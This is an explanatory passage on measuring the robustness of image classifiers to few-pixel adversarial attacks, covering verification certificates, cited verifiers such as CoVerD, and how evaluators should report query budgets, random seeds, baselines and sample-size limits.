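Only a proof can show that no attack exists within a given limit. Verification programs are designed to produce such proofs by analysing the network. A proof that no change of up to three pixels succeeds means that *d*\*(*x*), the size of the smallest successful change, is at least four. If a search has also found an eight-pixel attack, *d*\*(*x*) is between four and eight.

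The five images from the robustness curve show how attacks and certificates work together. The certified sizes here are invented.

| Image | Smallest attack found | Certified safe up to | Status at a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | fooled |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | unknown |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | safe |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | unknown |
| 5 | none | 5 | safe |

At a limit of five pixels, the attacks prove that the model fails on at least 20% of the images, and the certificates prove that it is robust on at least 40%. The remaining 40% are undecided. With attacks alone, the evaluator could conclude only that the model is robust on at most 80%.

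Sometimes the two bounds meet. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a verifier found either a certificate or an adversarial example for every test image on two networks that read handwritten digits, which gave the networks' exact accuracy under attack at every limit tested. However, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Verifiers therefore either produce looser bounds or take more computing time.

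Few-pixel attacks add a further difficulty because a 32 by 32 image has about 9.3 trillion sets of five pixels to consider. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) builds on a method for checking many sets at once. If a verifier proves that the label stays correct however the pixels in a block of 80 change, it has covered all 24 million sets of five within that block. Covering the image would still take at least 386,000 such blocks. Larger blocks reduce the number but are harder to prove safe, since they allow more changes than the attacker could make. The paper's verifier, CoVerD, predicts which mixture of block sizes will be fastest.

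Researchers are still making progress on this problem. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) computes tighter bounds for few-pixel changes and speeds up the leading verifier by 1.24 to 7.07 times on its hardest benchmarks. *FocusBranch* (2026) uses branch-and-bound, which splits a difficult case into smaller ones and tries to settle each separately.

A certificate covers only the kind of change it describes. A network that is safe against any five-pixel change may still fail when someone rotates the picture or applies a photo filter. Certificates also don't cover a commercial service whose weights the evaluator can't inspect. In both situations, an attack search may be the only practical test, despite its limits.

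### What an evaluator should report

The budget should include every query, not only those in the final run, because tuning, restarts and reversing unnecessary changes also use queries and help the attack. When a baseline uses gradients, the evaluator should count those computations too, as Cinà and colleagues do. It is true and useful to report "no attack found within five pixels after 10,000 queries per image", but calling the model "robust to five-pixel attacks" goes far beyond what the search can support.

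Evolutionary searches depend on random choices, so one run per image is not enough. A study should report the number of random seeds, the success rate of a typical run and the share of images that at least one run broke. The two rates can differ greatly. If each run has an independent 30% chance of breaking an image, ten runs have a 97% chance of breaking it at least once, but use ten times as many queries. The share broken by at least one run matters for security because an attacker needs only one success. The single-run rate is better for comparing algorithms given the same number of queries.

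A Pareto search needs at least two simple baselines. Random search with the same starting candidates and number of queries shows whether selection helps. A single-objective attack followed by reversal reached three pixels on the spaniel, so comparing against it shows whether the quality objective was worth including. An evaluator with full access to the model should also add a strong gradient attack.

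The evaluator should also name the software and check that it works, because a broken baseline attack makes a new search look stronger than it is and hides weaknesses in the model. Cinà and colleagues found that APGD scored 90.9% on their measure with one public library and 26% with another, although both were supposed to implement the same attack.

Bartlett and colleagues used only photographs that one of their models classified correctly with 80% to 90% confidence, partly because more confident predictions might be hard to overturn. Their success rates may therefore be higher than on a random sample. Small samples also add uncertainty. If an attack fails on all of 20 randomly chosen images, it could still succeed on up to about 14% of similar images, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it fails on all of 500, that limit falls to 0.6%. Both limits apply only to the attack tested, not to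 stronger ones.

Human reviewers need to confirm that the altered inputs still deserve their original labels. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. They argue that many attacks changed fewer than 200 of 50,176 pixels, too few to hide the object. However, MOEA/D changed 12% of the spaniel photograph before reversal. The reviewers should see altered and unaltered images mixed together, without knowing which are which, so that the evaluator can tell how many disagreements with the original labels the attack caused.
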